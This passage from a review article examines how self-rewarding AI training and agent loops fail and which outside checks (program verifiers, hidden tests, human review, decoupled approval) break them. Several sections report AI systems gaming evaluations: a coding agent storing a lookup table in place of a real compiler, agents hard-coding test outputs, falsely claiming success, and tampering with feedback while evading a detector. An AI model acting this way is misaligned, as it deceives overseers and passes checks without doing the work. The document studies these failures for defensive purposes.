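The evaluator based on signups might have helped in two ways, by blocking bad edits and by telling the agent how much each edit had changed the count. Park and Choi separated these by running three more trials in which the agent learned only whether its edit had passed. Final signups averaged 110.0 (104, 104 and 122), compared with 113.0 (92, 117 and 130) when the agent also saw the change in signups. Blocking bad edits therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit, although a moderate effect of the extra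 information could easily go undetected in three trials.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its experiment used one agent model, one main task and three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi had planned to count an accepted edit as a failure only if it changed nothing. No accepted edit on the signup task met that definition, because the bad ones lowered signups, so they widened the definition to include harmful edits. The change is sensible and they disclose it, but their main hypothesis couldn't have been tested under the original definition.

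The simulator is a bigger limitation. Its creators chose how strongly each property of the page affects signups, and a different choice could have made the agent's popular-looking additions succeed. They point out that expert ideas also often fail in tests with real website visitors, so the general pattern is plausible, but the figures of 56 and 44 percent are specific to this simulator. Real signups would also arrive late and vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only visible increases could reject many good edits.

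### Tasks a judge can check by reading

Park and Choi also gave the agent a task that evaluators should be able to judge by reading the files. The pages had to contain a form, an email box and a submit button, have exactly three steps, and use between 40 and 80 words. Every evaluator knew these requirements. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, while the evaluator that trusted the agent's claims still accepted useless edits half the time. The judge's errors on the signup task therefore came largely from missing information. The agent's claims were uninformative even when the evidence was in the files.

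Programming often resembles the task with written requirements. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives coding agents problems that are easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected test results directly into the program or editing the test files. Gabor and colleagues compared several ways to detect cheating, including a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. They found that the judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating and that the hidden tests added very little.

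Park and Choi take this as support for their view, since someone who reads the program can see that it contains hard-coded answers. The support is indirect, because Gabor and colleagues tested whether a judge can recognise cheating, while the signup experiment tests whether a judge can predict the effect of an honest edit. A program that doesn't cheat can still fail to do what its users need.

A judge can also miss failures that software could detect. Park and Choi cite work by Advani on agents that confidently report success on tasks they have failed. No combination of five judges and five prompts caught these false reports reliably, even though programs could check the true outcomes. Even when a task has a checkable result, a judge has to see the evidence and use it correctly to be reliable.

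Developers seem to prefer objective checks when available. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published designs for agents that work through a task repeatedly without step-by-step instructions. In 70 percent of the designs, the main check was a fixed test or a rule that software can apply, while 22 percent relied mainly on a model's judgement. All 50 designs came from one public library and are not a sample of agents in use.

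When only a model can judge the result, Macedo recommends using a different model from the one that did the work. This should reduce the risk that the two share blind spots. It wouldn't have been enough in the signup experiment, where the judge was already a different and stronger model but had no access to the number of people who had signed up.

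## Which outside signals break a loop, and how strong they must be

In Park and Choi's experiment, a signup count that the agent couldn't influence blocked every harmful edit. Few tasks have such a count, so developers usually need other signals, and which ones help depends on the loop. Breaking a self-reward loop requires someone or something other than the agent to evaluate its work, and breaking a memory loop requires the same kind of outside check on the successes it records. In a sampling loop, the evaluations may already be correct, but the agent doesn't try anything new, so evaluating its usual strategy more accurately won't break the loop.

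| Signal | Sampling loop | Self-reward loop | Memory loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution or proof checking | Doesn't help with untried strategies | Breaks it if the check covers the real goal | Breaks it if the check decides what the agent stores |
| Small labelled set for early stopping | Doesn't help | Limits the damage | Can reveal a decline |
| Unlabelled text | Doesn't help with untried strategies | Breaks it if the model didn't write or choose the text | Rarely applies |
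| Human review | Helps if reviewers propose alternatives | Breaks it if the agent can't sway the reviewers | Breaks it if reviewers see real outcomes |
| Judge from another model family | Helps if the judge proposes alternatives | Weakens it if the judge makes different mistakes | Weakens it on the same condition |
| Forced exploration | Breaks it if the reward is correct | Delays the decline at best | Helps if an outside check compares the results |

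### Programs and proof checkers

Some tasks are hard to do but easy for software to check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* gives the example of indefinite integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given function. This can be very difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points. Similarly, a mathematician may take years to find a proof, but Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, verifies it in seconds.

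A program that checks answers, such as a compiler or proof checker, breaks a self-reward loop directly, because a wrong answer gets no reward however often the model repeats it. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that these checks stay reliable as the model improves, since training the model doesn't alter them. Majority votes among the model's own answers do change with every update.

Software checks only what someone has specified. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. If a translation was wrong, a valid proof of the wrong statement would still have earned the reward. The problem is worse for ordinary programs because their tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

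### Passing the tests without doing the job

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of a program. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each required feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in the same query.

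The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever attempt had the higher visible score, so it kept the lookup table. Selecting among attempts had much the same effect as reinforcement, even though the agent's weights never changed.

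The visible score rose by 44 points while the hidden score fell by 43, which is clearly reward hacking. Most of the gaps between the two scores are weaker evidence of it. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, yet they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. Combining features may be harder than writing them separately. If so, the gap shows that the visible tests are too easy, but it doesn't show that trying to pass them made the program worse.

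Adding visible tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the developers added tests that combined features, the database's gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points. Keeping some tests hidden works better as a warning. But if developers repeatedly use hidden test scores to choose among agents, those tests gradually become another target for optimization.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious leak, found while training a 4-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. The model uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, which a parser converts into a form the tools can run. Many parsers also repair small formatting mistakes. If the rollout then succeeds, the reward reinforces all of it, including the malformed text. The agent doesn't control the tests, but they can't detect a mistake the parser has repaired, so the update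 is the same whether the format was right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on 160 tasks it could already solve occasionally. One publicly available training recipe collapsed by the 11th pass. A stricter version gave no reward to rollouts with invalid commands, but it inspected the commands only after the parser had repaired them. Its success rate levelled off at 74.5 percent, then began to collapse at the 42nd pass, with visible format problems. When they also checked the raw text, the model didn't collapse, and its success rate peaked at 87.3 percent. Later fixes to the training system raised the peak to 95.8 percent. The two looser recipes still collapsed with those fixes, which is good evidence that the raw-text check was necessary.

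Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong repairs. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 bug-fixing tasks whose tests correctly failed the faulty program and passed the official repair. They had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs and ran the training scorer on them. On 5,351 of the tasks, a wrong repair earned full reward. Strengthening the weak tests lowered the apparent success of the model being trained on the training tasks but improved its results on new ones.

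### When the model checks an easy fact itself

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, one solution is (9 − 4) × 6. A solution takes some searching to find but is easy to check.

He, Zuo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then was prompted to check it and answer true or false. This verdict served as the reward. They also used a program that determined the correct verdict. It is not entirely clear from their wording whether the program affected the reward, but they track the model's verdicts separately from the true scores, which suggests that they used the program only to measure progress.

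Both models did much better on new puzzles than models rewarded for low uncertainty, but this was an easy comparison because rewards for low uncertainty had already led models to repeat themselves. Majority-vote reward lasted longer in earlier experiments and would have been a harder test. At around step 200, the model's verdicts agreed with the truth less often, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit its own checker. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, but a coin toss would also be right half the time. The continued rise in the true score is better evidence.

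The check also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, the one that told it to judge only the expression provided and not look for a new one. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from above 60 percent to above 80 percent.

Self-verification is still a self-reward loop, because the model itself judges whether each expression is correct. If training taught it to answer "true" every time, every expression would earn full reward, including wrong ones. He, Zuo and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model, but external validation requires the verdict to come from outside the agent. The loop is fairly safe while the model can do the sum, much as a pupil can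 check a division by multiplying back, whereas majority voting is closer to marking a spelling test from memory.

A few lines of code could check Countdown answers perfectly. Self-verification would be more useful for tasks where nobody can write such a program, but the model's checks are likely to be less reliable on those tasks. The experiment shows that self-verification can sustain training for a while when answers are easy to check, but it provides little evidence about tasks where checking is difficult.

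### A few labels, or a lot of ordinary text

A developer who can't afford correct answers for every training problem may still be able to buy a few hundred. The developer can hold those problems out of training, test the model on them at intervals, and stop training when accuracy falls. This catches a decline that would not show up in the model's own reward.

A small set of test problems is enough to detect a large decline. An accuracy of 79 percent measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so the fall from 79.2 to 47.5 percent in the repetition of SRT would be unmistakable, but a fall of 3 points could be chance. With 500 problems, the standard error is still about 1.8 points.

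Early stopping preserves earlier gains but doesn't correct mistakes the model already makes. It can also fail if the labelled problems are easier than the rest, because accuracy may stay steady on them while it falls on the others. And if the developer uses the same small set to pick the best of many saved versions, the choice will depend partly on luck.

Ordinary text can provide a reward without labels, because a model can reason about a passage and predict what comes next, and the passage contains the answer. He, Zuo and colleagues describe RLP, which rewards reasoning for making the actual continuation more probable. If reasoning raises the probability of the next fragment from 10 to 40 percent, the gain is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A model can't earn this reward by repeating a favourite answer unless the text continues that way.

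Another method, DuPO, has the model reconstruct the original input from its own output. For translation, this would mean translating the result back. Untranslated text would be the easiest to reconstruct, so a reward for reconstruction needs a separate check that the output is a translation.

He, Zuo and colleagues expect rewards from text to scale well because there is so much of it, but they didn't test these methods. The text has to come from outside the loop. If an earlier version of the model wrote or filtered it, the model's own preferences can re-enter training through the data, as in Pope's example of models preparing data for their successors. Even when people wrote the text, the model earns reward only for predicting what they wrote, including their mistakes.

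### Judges that share the model's mistakes

When no program can check an answer, developers often have another language model judge it. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 20 percent of problems wrongly and its judge gives the wrong verdict on 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer on 4 percent of all problems. This rises to 12 percent if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 20 percent if they fail on exactly the same problems, because the judge then accepts every wrong answer.

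*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues showing that checking helps less when the model that checks is similar to the model that answers. The paper's own tests with three small models from different families are consistent with this. For most of the models, one of the other two was better at picking out correct answers than the model itself.

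They built a training method on this. The models answer a problem in turn, each seeing the previous answers, and the last answer counts as the group's. The order changes on each pass through the data. For every earlier answer $y_i$ to a problem $x$, the method computes

$$r_i=\ln p_i(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\ln p_i(y_N\mid x),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/3}}$$

where $y_N$ is the group's answer and $p_i$ is the probability under the model that wrote $y_i$. The score $r_i$ measures how much more likely the group's answer becomes once that model has its own answer in front of it. This borrows from *peer prediction*, a family of methods for scoring people's reports by how well they predict other people's reports when nobody knows the truth.

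Each model then imitates its own answer with a strength of $\alpha_i$. An answer that makes the group's answer 20 times as likely gets a weight of 0.27, while one that makes it 20 times less likely gets 0.73. Imitating an answer makes it more probable, so a model reinforces its answer more strongly when that answer disagrees with the group's. Feng and colleagues describe these larger updates as corrections towards the group, but the formula doesn't push the model in that direction. Each model also learns from the group's answer when it goes last, and from answers it wrote after reading those of others, which may explain the gains.

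Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose modestly, by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three maths tests. On one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 21.4 to 25.5 percent, whereas it scored 20.2 percent after training to imitate its majority answers. On another test it rose from 32.6 to 33.8 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The models trained on the test questions without their answers. Progress mostly levelled off within five passes, which is too few to rule out a later collapse.

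This is an intermediate case between self-reward and external validation. Each model gets part of its signal from others that it doesn't control, but every verdict comes from within the group, so nothing corrects a mistake that all three models share. The theory behind the method assumes that the group's signal never gets worse, which excludes this problem. Taken literally, its equations predict that any group with some initial ability will reach perfect accuracy, but the trained models finished between about 15 and 90 percent.

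### Human review, and questions about actions not taken

People can judge work that no program can check, but coding agents already write more code than developers can read, which is why Zhao and colleagues were concerned about tests. An agent may also influence its reviewers. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and could earn higher ratings by making the user easier to satisfy. The ratings would still come from a person, but the agent would partly control them, so they would no longer be external validation.

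*Decoupled approval* is a way of learning from such ratings. At each step, the agent samples one action to take and, separately, another to ask the supervisor about. The supervisor rates the second action, and training reinforces or discourages only that one.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press it. Now suppose the agent is trained with decoupled approval and chooses each action half the time. A question about working gets a rating of 1 or 11, depending on whether the agent has just pressed the button, for an average of 6. A question about pressing the button gets 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Pressing the button inflates both ratings equally, so training still favours work.

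In general, if $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating of action $k$ in situation $s$ and $c$ is the distortion, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The distortion disappears because it depends on the action taken, which the agent chose independently of $k$, and because $\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)$ averages zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated building where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by pushing the blocks.

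| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
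| Reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradient, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from it. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval itself, because the agent optimized only the rating of its next action and so had no incentive to seek out the blocks.

The detector's failure is a warning about outside signals in general. Before this training, it had caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

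These results come from two runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward. Real reviewers would be less accurate and would have to judge actions whose consequences they never saw. The guarantee also fails if an action specifically raises its own rating, as a persuasive but useless report might. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about distortions is too strong for many real settings.

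Decoupled approval doesn't by itself break a sampling loop, because the agent uses the same policy to choose which actions to ask about and which to take. An action that the agent takes once in a thousand steps is also rare among its questions. However, asking about an action is safer than trying it, so designers could add questions about strategies the agent never uses.

### How strong the signal must be

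Developers may want to combine a little outside checking with a lot of self-reward. The following illustrative calculation estimates how much weight the checks need, assuming an idealised update in which a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose the model's majority answer to a problem is wrong. A share $\lambda$ of updates uses a correct verifier, whose reward has weight $w$, and the rest reward the majority answer with weight 1. The log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one then change on average by

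$$\frac{\lambda w-(1-\lambda)}{\beta}$$

per update. The right answer gains ground only if $w$ is greater than $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. If the developer verifies 5 percent of updates, each one must count more than 19 times as much as an ordinary update.

An outside signal must be stronger to break a loop when checks are unreliable. Some tests, like the weak ones in *Arctic-SWE*, accept both right and wrong answers, so the model can't learn from them which is right. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model is worse, because it rewards the wrong answer instead of the right one.

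| Share of updates verified | Minimum weight, perfect checks | If 30% of checks accept both answers | If 30% of checks favour the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 141 | 248 |
| 5% | 19 | 27 | 48 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

If half the checks favour the wrong answer, no weight is enough. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so a developer can also meet the threshold by reducing the self-reward. Turning off the self-reward would remove the threshold, but would also lose the benefits of self-reward on problems where the majority is right.

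The outside signal doesn't have to stay strong, because self-reward starts to reinforce the right answer once it becomes the majority. The average change in log-odds is then $(\lambda w+1-\lambda)/\beta$. Early checks therefore help more than late ones. Suppose $\beta$ and $w$ are both 10, and the right answer starts at 30 percent against 70 for the wrong one, which is a log-odds of −0.85. A single verified update adds 1.0 and raises the right answer to about 54 percent. If 19 self-rewarded updates came first, the log-odds would fall to −2.75, and the same check would raise the right answer to only 15 percent. So a weight below 19 can be enough if the check comes first.

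The calculation assumes that the verified and unverified updates concern the same problem. In practice, a developer is more likely to have correct answers for 5 percent of the problems and none for the rest. The checks then help with the unlabelled problems only as far as learning carries over from the labelled ones, which isn't guaranteed however heavily the labelled problems are weighted.

The right answer also has to appear among the rollouts. If the model produces it 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of batches of eight don't contain it, and an algorithm that compares rollouts learns nothing from those batches. Even if the developer verified 5 percent of all updates, only about 0.4 percent would then carry useful outside information. If each of those counted as much as before, the minimum weight would rise from 19 to about 250. If the model never produces the right answer, no weight is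 high enough, because there is no correct rollout to reinforce.

### Making the agent try something else

Forced exploration makes the agent take actions it would normally avoid, so that the existing reward applies to strategies it has neglected. It adds no new evaluation of those strategies. If a developer raises the share of rollouts that use option B from 1 percent to 5 percent, the share of eight-rollout batches that include B rises from 8 percent to 34 percent.

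Making unusual choices more likely works best when a single choice is enough to reveal the better option, but many strategies need several unusual choices in a row. For the imaginary chess program, raising the probability of each of its five blunders to one in ten would make the full sequence happen once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in $10^{15}$. The sequence would still be rare, and the program would play badly in the meantime.

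The simplest way for a language model to explore is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. He, Zuo and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 with majority-vote reward. The lower temperatures made vote accuracy unstable. The highest kept training stable for longer but reduced the model's best performance, so they settled on 1.0. A higher temperature can't repair a faulty reward, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with a correct verifier. Random changes to individual tokens may produce more mistakes and rewordings than new methods, so prompting the model for a different approach could be a better way to explore.

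In a memory loop, the equivalent is to hide the record occasionally. For one loaf in ten, the cook could put the recipe card away, let the dough rest for an hour before baking, and have someone who doesn't know the resting time taste the bread.
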